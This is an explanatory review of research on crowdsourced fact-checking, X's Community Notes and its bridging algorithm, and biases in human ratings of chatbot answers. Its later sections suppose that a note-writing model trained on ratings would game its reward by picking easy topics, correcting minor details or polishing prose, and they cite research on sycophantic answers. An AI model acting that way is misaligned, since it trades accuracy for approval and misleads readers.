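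Yet a crowd of 26 from the better half was not significantly closer to the fact-checkers than a mixed crowd of the same size. In a crowd that large, weaker raters' mistakes had already mostly cancelled out. Selection saved money, because a crowd of high scorers needed only about half as many people to match the level of agreement among fact-checkers. Godel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Knowledgeable crowds gained a point or so under simple voting, and with machine learning ten knowledgeable people did as well as 25 ordinary ones.

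This is to be expected if the errors left in a large crowd are mostly shared, because selecting raters doesn't help with an item that fools informed and uninformed people alike. A developer with a budget for only three or five judgements per item should therefore choose raters carefully, while one with a budget for thirty can worry less about selection and should put the effort into evidence.

Showing raters the source had a similarly modest effect. It raised the crowd's correlation with fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06, and the difference was statistically significant only with 24 or more raters. Allen and colleagues suggest that a publisher's name helps when the publisher's reputation conflicts with how plausible the headline seems. An unlikely story is more believable when it comes from a trusted newspaper, but learning that a wild headline comes from a disreputable site adds no new information.

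### Political balance

Balancing a crowd between Democrats and Republicans mainly serves to make its verdicts acceptable. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of all Americans, considered fact-checkers biased. They did not pay raters for agreeing with fact-checkers, because critics could then have accused the crowd of the same bias.

In their study, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd made up only of Democrats was not significantly more accurate than a politically balanced one. Resnick and colleagues found a wider political gap. When raters did no research, three or four liberals could match one journalist, but a panel of 18 conservatives could not.

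Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth, an offset that the rater's group shares, and the individual's own noise. Averaging many raters removes the noise but leaves the offset. Journalists have an offset too, and it is closer to that of liberal raters. Liberals in the sample may have known more about the subjects in the news, or liberals and journalists may lean the same way. Comparing the groups with each other cannot distinguish these explanations, because the truth is never observed, so it cannot show who is better at spotting falsehoods. A developer who keeps only the raters who best match the reference labels will therefore also import whatever slant those labels have.

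A balanced crowd cancels the two groups' offsets only if the offsets are roughly equal and opposite, so it does not correct for a falsehood that appeals to both sides. The method also relies on the two political camps being about the same size, which is an unusual feature of American politics. Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority.

Politically mixed groups may also help people think, as well as cancel out their biases. *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians* reports two experiments, with 180 and 240 participants, in which people judged 20 political statements, saw what other participants thought, and then revised their answers. Accuracy improved, relative to a control group, only when the others were politically mixed. Simoiu and colleagues found that showing people the most popular answer made crowds worse, but the two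 findings don't quite conflict, because participants in these experiments had committed to a judgement before they saw anyone else's. A developer could therefore copy the procedure and still keep the independent first answers.

### Letting raters look for evidence

The largest improvement in these studies came from having raters consult something other than the article. Resnick and colleagues randomly assigned lay raters to three versions of the task. The first group only read the article. The second also spent up to five minutes using a search engine to look for evidence on both sides, and pasted in a link to the best page they found. Instead of searching, the third group reviewed up to four links that the second group had submitted. These were the links most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and among all raters together, and they were often the same page.

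| | Article only | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one lay rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

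Without research, 54 raters could not match two journalists, but about 15 raters who had each done their own search did as well as three journalists. The estimate of 15 is rough, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 53. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for a rating with research and $0.50 for one without, but they estimated that research would reduce the cost of matching one journalist's judgement from $5.50 to $4 per article.

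The last two columns compare raters who reviewed the same links with raters who searched for themselves. Those who reviewed the same links agreed more with one another and were individually at least as good, but the independent searchers did better once the researchers averaged five or more ratings. If a popular link is misleading, everyone who reads it makes the same mistake, whereas people who search separately will often find different pages and make different mistakes. Giving raters the evidence therefore saves time without making the results worse when a project collects only one judgement per item, but a project that plans to average many judgements should let at least some of its raters search for themselves.

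Searching helped more on some articles than on others. On articles from low-quality sites, it cut the number of raters needed to match one journalist from about 16 to four. On the 109 political articles in the Facebook set, the number only fell from about six to five. Liberals' and conservatives' ratings of those political articles did become more similar, with the correlation rising from 0.69 to 0.81, but not noticeably more accurate. The sample is small, so this pattern could be due to chance.

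Some of the search version's gain may come from more diligent raters, because its instructions were harder and only 28% of the people assigned to it passed the entry test, compared with 41% for the simplest version. The journalists also worked under the search version's rules, so part of the closer match might reflect both groups having found the same pages.

### When searching makes things worse

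Several members of Godel and colleagues' team later studied searching directly and found what looks like the opposite. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people were encouraged or required to search online before judging a popular news article. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. In the first, it raised the share of judgements that rated such an article true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false or misleading.

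The effect was about as strong three to six months after publication, which suggests that searching doesn't fail only when a story is new. It also appeared with articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily. However, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study with 104 participants, found that viewers trusted misinforming videos less after an internet search.

The likely reason is what the search engine returned. In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. When they looked up a false article, 38% of them saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they looked up a true one. Searches that used the article's own headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Queries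 with that phrase led to unreliable sites in 63% of cases, but queries that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. Publishers of false stories often use distinctive phrases that no reliable outlet repeats, so a reader who searches for such a phrase finds only other versions of the same story.

Aslett and colleagues' findings and Resnick and colleagues' conflict less than they seem to, because searching also made people more willing to believe true articles. In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, belief in true articles rose by 7.2 points and belief in false ones by 5.7; in the fifth, the rises were 15 and 10.7 points. Searching mainly made people more trusting, and slightly widened the gap between belief in true articles and belief in false ones. A correlation with journalists' ratings reflects that gap but not the general rise in belief, so a crowd of searchers can match journalists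 better even while each member accepts more falsehoods. The three experiments in which the same people judged an article twice are less encouraging, since belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones. Resnick and colleagues compared separate groups of people, as the first and fifth experiments did.

Which measure matters depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If the aim is to rank articles from most to least reliable, a general rise in trust is harmless. If raters give true-or-false verdicts that go directly into a dataset, that rise increases the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong items that raters accept as correct. Instructions could probably reduce the damage by asking raters to describe the underlying event in their own words instead of pasting in the claim, and to look for evidence both for and against it. Resnick and colleagues asked for evidence on both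 sides. Neither study tested a ban on copying the headline, but trying one would cost almost nothing.

### Briefs, and knowing what is hard to check

Another option is to do some of the research for the raters. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) gave people short briefings before they judged claims that professionals had already checked. The most useful kind broke a claim into questions and answered each one. One claim was that Social Security, the American public pension system, "was basically invented" at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and that Franklin Roosevelt got the idea there. Its brief explained what social security is, when Roosevelt's law passed and who drew up the proposal, naming several Wisconsin academics.

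Crowd workers judged 500 such claims as true, false or in between, using a search engine that blocked fact-checking sites. The question-and-answer briefs raised their accuracy by 10% compared with the search engine alone and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to about seven. Graduate students who volunteered for a smaller version took twice as long as the crowd workers. They were already more accurate without briefs, and briefs improved their accuracy by only 4%. Briefs written by people helped more than those generated by a language model.

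The briefs also tempted people to stop their research early. About 45% of crowd workers who received a human-written brief never used the search engine, and they were less accurate than those who did. People can evidently mistake a good summary of part of the evidence for all of it. Raters given a set of links or other prepared evidence could make the same mistake.

Fan and colleagues also asked everyone to rate each claim as easy, medium or hard to check. These ratings were almost no guide to accuracy, since people were only 4% more accurate on the claims they called easy, and equally accurate on the medium and hard ones. Their written explanations suggest that some checks felt easy because they left out the difficult part. Many people cited no evidence and relied on general plausibility, arguing for example that something could not be true because the government would be unable to enforce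 it. Someone checking a sales figure would accept the first total they found, whereas a professional would check the year, the country and what counted as a sale.

Raters in Resnick and colleagues' study could also say that they lacked the information to judge an article. They chose that answer for no more than 3% of ratings on average, in any version of the task. One of the four journalists chose it for 54 articles, about one in seven, but the other three hardly ever did. Letting lay raters decide which claims to leave to experts would therefore be risky, and a test on a sample with reference labels is a better guide. All of this assumes that the developer decides who rates what. Allen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to systems such as Twitter's Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, where people choose which posts to judge.

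## Letting volunteers choose what to rate on Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. These volunteers choose which posts to write notes about and which notes to rate.

The system is also far larger than any of the experiments with news stories. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, count about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. X publishes the ratings and the code that processes them, so outsiders can rerun the system and see, for example, what would change if some of the raters had not taken part. Meta, YouTube and TikTok have announced or launched similar systems.

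### From a proposed note to a public one

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in 2021. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, nearly always with links to sources. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "missing key points". Newcomers can only rate notes at first. They can write notes once their ratings have helped settle the status of five notes.

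At first only contributors can see a note, and its status is "Needs More Ratings". Once it has at least five ratings, an algorithm can score it. If the score is high enough, X shows the note to everyone under the post. Most notes are never shown to everyone. In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) looked at about 414,000 English notes from September 2024 to June 2025. Contributors had rated 7.8% of them helpful and 4.1% not helpful, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings.

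The algorithm does not count votes. It uses *bridging*, an aggregation rule that favours items approved by raters who usually disagree with each other.

### The bridging formula

The algorithm turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term, $i_n$, is the approval that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it largely determines whether X displays the note. The algorithm infers viewpoints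 from the ratings alone, by placing people who rate notes alike close together. X does not ask raters about their politics.

To fit the model, the algorithm minimises its squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large terms:

$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\Big(\mu^2 + \sum_u i_u^2 + \sum_n i_n^2\Big) + 0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2 + \sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The Community Notes model penalises the note term five times as heavily as viewpoints (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). It therefore attributes as much approval as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to the note itself.

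A small example shows the effect. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0.5, that all raters are equally generous, so $i_u$ is 0, and that there are two camps of raters with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Four notes each receive ten ratings. Minimising the expression above gives these values:

| Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Overall approval | Note term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
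| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Eight of the ten raters like the note in the second row, but its note term is zero. With a viewpoint of 0.5, the model predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the second. These predictions match all ten ratings, which leaves nothing for the note term to explain. In the third row, nobody from the other camp has rated the note, so either term could explain the approval. The model penalizes the viewpoint term less, so it attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint. A majority vote would rank the note with 80% approval above the one with 60%, and bridging reverses that order.

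The note term measures approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain. A note's truth affects this term only as far as raters can recognise it. A false note that convinces both camps will score well, as it would with a politically balanced panel, and a correct note that one camp rejects will score close to zero.

The algorithm also bridges disagreement along only one dimension, which runs roughly from political left to right. For *Two Fault Lines*, Andreas Andreou and Michael Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but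 X clearly publishes a smaller share of notes on subjects where people distrust official sources. It published 9.0% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, compared with 27.2% of notes about scams.

### How accurate the notes are

The best-known check on the notes' accuracy is a 2024 review by Mathew Allen (not the Allen who led the 2021 study of news links) and colleagues. It covered notes on COVID-19 vaccination from the system's first year of public operation. An infectious-disease doctor and a virologist helped review a random sample of 205 notes, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the notes before settling their differences. The Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of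 the notes were entirely accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies.

This is a very good result for unpaid volunteers on a medical subject. However, one of the researchers, Nimit Desai, said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", so many of these claims were probably easy to refute. The figure also excludes false posts without notes and correct notes that never reached the public. Stewart and colleagues cite a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never displayed 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US election.

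*Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022), an earlier comparison with professionals, matched tweets that had Birdwatch notes with fact-checks by journalists. Note writers then labelled each tweet as misleading or not. Professionals had rated 1,793 of the matched tweets as credible, mostly credible or not credible, and the majority of note writers agreed with them on 1,492, or 83%. Calling every tweet misleading would have scored higher, at 89%, because the professionals had rated 1,593 of these tweets not credible. Of the 200 that the professionals considered credible or mostly credible, the volunteers called 170 misleading.

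Not all of those 170 were mistakes by the crowd. Some tweets contained two claims, and the volunteers and journalists had checked different ones. Still, the agreement rate is weak evidence of whether volunteers can tell true posts from false ones, because people rarely write a note about a post they believe.

*Fact-check?* (2026) offers more direct evidence from about 19,000 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Contributors had written critical notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among posts with a critical note, X displayed one on 27.5% of those judged false and 15.5% of those judged true. Both the writing and the rating of notes therefore favour correcting posts that Grok considers false. Because Grok's verdicts are the reference labels, mistakes that Grok and the crowd share would go unnoticed.

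### Reliance on professional fact-checkers

Volunteers often respond to claims that professionals have already checked. Most of the tweets that Saeed and colleagues matched repeated a claim that a fact-checker had checked before the tweet appeared. Volunteers responded first to only 129 of the 2,208 matched tweets, though in those cases they were about ten times faster than fact-checkers.

Stewart and colleagues searched 671,358 notes in all languages and found that only 3.2% linked to certified fact-checking organisations. Contributors rated 12.7% of those notes helpful, compared with 8.1% of the others. Volunteers probably rely on professionals more than the links show, since a writer can read a fact-check and then cite the government report it mentions. The higher approval rate may be partly because a fact-check gives raters something solid to consult, and partly because claims that professionals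 have already resolved are easier to judge.

Professional fact-checking and crowdsourced notes compete for support. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking partners with a system modelled on Community Notes. Meta's payments had been one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations, and 30% of them expected to publish less. If they do, volunteers will have less professional work to draw on.

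### Plausible claims attract fewer ratings

Volunteers can skip posts that are difficult to judge, whereas a paid panel has to judge whatever it receives. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether this leaves plausible falsehoods uncorrected. They collected posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025 that had a proposed note calling them misleading. They recruited 382 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant saw 15 posts without the notes and rated, on five-point scales, how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check. Two people rated each post. The researchers dropped posts that neither rater considered a claim about vaccine safety, which left 2,250.

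X had displayed a note on only 6.9% of these posts. The rate was 10.5% for posts that participants considered easy to check and 4.6% for posts they considered both believable and hard to check, which made up more than a fifth of the sample. Claims that seemed harder to check also tended to seem more believable.

Contributors proposed about as many notes on hard posts as on easy ones, so a shortage of notes does not explain the difference. But they rated the notes on hard posts less often. For each extra point of difficulty, the leading note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings, from an average of 69. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the effort of evaluating notes on difficult claims.

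They also tested several other explanations:

- **Worse notes.** Notes on the hardest posts had slightly fewer links (3.5 on average, compared with 4.0 on the easiest), and raters more often said that key points were missing. They did not call these notes incorrect, badly sourced or biased any more often.
- **Less attention to the post.** The gap remained after the researchers accounted for likes, reposts and the author's number of followers.
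- **True claims.** Raters would be right to ignore a note that wrongly criticises a true post. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check every post with web search, and it judged 21% of the hardest posts true, compared with 18% of the easiest, a difference too small to explain the result.

The last test relies on a model that might also misclassify plausible falsehoods as true, but *Fact-check?* provides independent support. Critical notes on posts that Grok classified as true received more ratings than notes on posts it classified as false, and the raters were more divided. Notes on hard vaccine posts received fewer ratings, so they do not look like mistaken notes on true posts.

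The weakest part of the study is its measure of difficulty. Two people who rated the same post barely agreed. The intraclass correlation was 0.075, which means that only about 7.5% of the variation in scores came from differences between posts, and the rest came from who rated them. Averaging two people's scores raises reliability to only about 14%. Wack and colleagues argue that random noise weakens a real relationship, so the true gap should be larger than the measured one. That is reasonable, because they assigned posts at random and hid the notes. But it is still unclear what the raters' slight agreement reflects, and a platform could not use such scores to find the posts that need help.

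The sample also has problems. It contains only posts with at least one proposed note, so it can't show whether contributors write notes on hard claims as often as on easy ones. It also leaves out posts that their authors had deleted by August 2025. Research cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) found that notes roughly double the odds that an author deletes a misleading post, so posts with successful notes were more likely to be missing. Their absence could have made the gap look larger or smaller. The 4.6% figure for the believable, hard-to-check group also represents only 23 of 496 posts.

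Laziness alone also doesn't explain the ratings very well. For each extra point of difficulty, helpful ratings fell by about 14% of their average and unhelpful ones by about 4%, but the two should fall in the same proportion if raters simply skipped hard posts. One possible reason is that some raters believed the post. A person who finds a claim convincing has little reason to approve a correction, and may not be sure enough to reject it either. Wack and colleagues could not observe why anyone moved on, but whatever the reason, someone collecting labels gets the fewest ratings on the falsehoods most likely to deceive.

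Notes on hard posts may get fewer ratings partly because they are displayed less often. Chuai and colleagues found that notes attract many more ratings once they are public, with displayed notes averaging 183 ratings and the others 69. But each extra point of difficulty reduced the chance of display by only 1.3 percentage points. Even if display caused the whole difference in ratings between the two groups, it would explain only about a quarter of the shortfall on hard posts.

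### Heavy raters and manipulation

Voluntary rating also gives a few people a large influence. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tenth are more partisan than the rest. When they reran X's algorithm without the ten most active of the 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes no longer qualified for display, because the remaining ratings did not show enough agreement.

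Three per cent is a lot for ten people to affect. But they weren't necessarily pushing bad notes, since removing honest ratings would also disqualify notes that had barely qualified.

Raters could also abuse the system deliberately. Wack and colleagues describe simulations by Truong and colleagues in which coordinated raters, making up 5% to 20% of the total, could completely suppress helpful notes on chosen subjects. Simulations cannot establish how often anyone actually does this. Saeed and colleagues found a suspicious case among real ratings from 2021, before X relied on bridging. A note on a tweet calling Joe Biden president in name only stated that he was indeed the president and cited PolitiFact and the Associated Press. Twelve of the note's 14 raters called those sources unreliable.

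Publishing a note can also polarize its ratings. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared, most often when the post was about health or politics or came from an influential account. After a note went public, raters who usually agreed with its writer rated it more positively, and those who usually disagreed rated it more negatively. Some of the notes were presumably right to remove. But a researcher who uses "helpful" as a label should record the date of the label, and preferably use only ratings from before the note went public.

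### AI writers and human raters

Since June 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while people still rate the notes. In February 2026 it added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note after an experienced contributor flags a post. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok selects which suggestions to use in the next version.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 note versions from the first three months, covering 10,600 posts. The feedback improved the notes in the eyes of raters. Final versions had higher helpfulness scores than first drafts, and notes with more revisions gained more. About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half of all suggestions included no link or anything else a reader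 could verify.

But few collaborative notes reached the public. They earned helpful status 1.8% of the time, compared with 9.0% for notes by people and 14.1% for notes by AI alone. The 1.8% may count each version separately, but even if every successful version belonged to a different post, only about 3% of the posts would have received a helpful note. The gap between AI and human writers is hard to interpret because they may have chosen different posts.

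The main obstacle was again a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, just enough for the algorithm to score it, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. About three-quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so Grok extended the system to posts that other writers had passed over, but the number of willing raters did not grow to match. AI can therefore solve a shortage of writers without solving the shortage of raters. Wack and colleagues found only a shortage of raters on their vaccine posts.

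### What training on community ratings would reward

In 2025 Li and colleagues proposed training note-writing models on the community's ratings. This would closely resemble RLHF, with the approval of a politically mixed crowd as the reward. A model could not earn a high score by pleasing only one political side, as it might under an ordinary vote, and raters would judge a short text with links they can open, which is easier than checking an unsourced answer. People would also rate each note before the public saw it, although they would be the same kind of people whose approval the model had learned to win.

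If the developer gives the model a reward of 1 when X displays its note and 0 when it doesn't, the model's easiest way to increase its reward might be to choose posts on topics where X displays notes more often. At the rates in *Two Fault Lines*, a note about a scam would get three times as much reward on average as one about COVID-19 or vaccines, and four times as much as one about immigration. The developer can remove this incentive by assigning the posts and comparing only notes on the same post.

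Even then, the model could choose which part of a post to correct. *Fact-check?* reports that, among displayed notes criticising posts that Grok judged true, 37% dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details rather than the central claim. Such notes can be useful, but if raters find them easier to approve, a model might learn to answer a misleading claim about vaccine deaths by correcting the year of the trial.

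The great majority of notes don't get enough ratings, which creates another problem. If the developer counts these notes as failures, the model learns to avoid whatever raters avoid. If the developer leaves them out, the model learns mostly from claims that volunteers found worth judging, which evidence from vaccine posts suggests are easier to check. Either way, the model learns little about correcting plausible falsehoods.

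De and colleagues examined which changes raters reward in 285 revisions that had used at least one suggestion. Revisions that included a formatting edit gained 0.081 points in helpfulness, about as much as the 0.085 points gained by those that included a challenge to a claim. Whether a suggestion contained a link or anything else verifiable made no detectable difference. The sample is small, and clarity does make a note better, so this does not prove that raters ignore facts. But a model trained on these scores could raise its own scores as much by improving its prose as by correcting its errors.

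A developer could measure the problem before relying on such a model. Paid raters could judge a random sample of the notes that volunteers left unrated, which would show how the missing ratings differ from the rest. Specialists could then check the accuracy of the notes the model writes for the same difficult posts before and after training, as Mathew Allen's team did for vaccine notes. If the helpfulness scores rose but accuracy did not, the model would have learned only to write notes that people approve of.

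## Rating a chatbot's answer compared with rating a news story

Someone who rates a news story or a community note judges one text, and usually one claim in it, while an annotator who compares two chatbot answers gives a single verdict on everything in them. Several experiments have tried to measure how much that verdict depends on the answers' factual accuracy.

### How much factual errors count

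*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how different errors affect people's ratings of a text. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models of the time. One group of crowd workers scored the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether the text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, a refusal to answer, or a change to information supplied in the request. The researchers then used a regression to predict the first group's scores from the second group's marks. The weight on each error is how many points a text's score is expected to fall if it contains that error.

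Refusing to answer lowered a text's score the most. Factual mistakes and changes to the supplied information also lowered scores, but by much less. Four of the ten kinds of error had no measurable effect, though these were so rare (under 1% of texts) that the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Factual errors could have a low weight because annotators notice them but don't much mind, or because they don't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations because crowd workers also marked the errors, and any factual errors they missed or imagined would shrink the weight. These workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

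A second experiment suggests that crowd workers' failure to notice errors is at least part of the explanation. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowd found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The crowd marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

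A third group of workers rated how assertive each text was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores, so assertiveness could account for about 46% of the variation in those scores ($0.68^2$). The direction of influence is unclear, because good answers may also seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, so cautious texts may have deserved some of their low scores. The comparison with the researchers' own error labels is stronger evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

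### Longer answers and more links

Length has a similar effect, and an experiment that directly varied it supports a causal claim. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They chose questions from exams and trivia quizzes that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Few participants knew the exam subjects, so they had to judge mainly from the explanation.

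Participants overestimated how often the answers were right when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more accurate. Participants were asked only about correctness, so they apparently took length as a sign of knowledge rather than rewarding thoroughness. When the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

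Public votes on chatbots also favour length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots\right)$$

Each $z$ compares the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of bulleted lists. If the answers have amounts $x_A$ and $x_B$ of the feature, the comparison starts from

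$$\frac{x_A - x_B}{x_A + x_B}$$

and a further rescaling puts different features on a common footing. The weight $\gamma$ is the amount that one unit of $z$ adds to the log-odds that voters choose A. Length had a weight of 0.249, far above the 0.031 for lists, which was the largest of the formatting weights. After this adjustment GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

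*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Visitors to the site cast 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. Answer length had a weight of 0.334, and the number of citations had a weight of 0.209.

The team then checked whether the citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, an AI model split the answers into claims, read the linked pages and judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273.

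Each weight gives the effect of a one-unit difference in the rescaled measure, not of one extra citation. The measure depends on relative differences, so four citations against two count the same as eight against four. If two otherwise evenly matched answers differ by one unit in supporting citations, the one with more should win about 57% of the time, because $\sigma(0.285) \approx 0.57$. The same difference in irrelevant citations also gives about 57%.

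Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so it does not establish that a chatbot can win votes by adding worthless links. A chatbot that has researched a question well may write a longer answer with more links of every kind, including some poor ones, and voters may like the research. An irrelevant link can also sit beside a true claim, so people who voted for these answers did not necessarily accept a falsehood. We also cannot tell from the votes whether people opened the links. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. This is what we would expect if few people clicked on them, but 800 conversations may be too few to detect a penalty. A direct test would show different people the same answer with its links removed, kept or replaced by irrelevant ones.

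When voters wanted to look up a fact, the weight they gave to length fell to 0.156, less than half the overall figure. But only 19% of the prompts were of this kind. Most people asked for analysis, recommendations or other help, and the facts were scattered through a longer answer.

### Medical answers that sound right

People sometimes accept wrong answers for reasons other than length. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, compared answers of similar length. They took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians assessed GPT-3's answers, and the team sorted them into high and low accuracy. The team then ran three experiments with 300 lay people, 100 in each.

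In the second experiment, each participant judged ten answers without knowing their source. The answers came from doctors or from the high- or low-accuracy groups of GPT-3 answers.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
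| How well readers understood it (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants' ratings of validity, trust and completeness did not differ significantly between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers. If a developer had used these people to filter out bad medical advice, they would have accepted 87% of the bad answers and only a slightly higher percentage of the good ones.

Readability may be part of the reason. Participants found GPT-3's answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors', some of which were hurried and full of typing errors. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

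An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if no physician called it inaccurate. The physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" put it in the low group. They also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate the material without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors, although physicians who knew the source scored GPT-3 lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers that lay people accepted may therefore have been more accurate than the label suggests.

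GPT-3 is also several generations out of date. Current models make far fewer medical mistakes, and this experiment did not measure how well people would spot the ones that remain. The participants only imagined being patients, and a person with the condition might read more carefully or already know something about it.

### Answers that agree with the user

A false answer can also appeal to an annotator because it repeats what the user believes. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *sycophancy*, which means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression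 estimated how much each feature changed the chance that annotators preferred an answer, with the other features held constant.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but GPT-4 labelled which answers were truthful, so any false answer it missed was counted as truthful.

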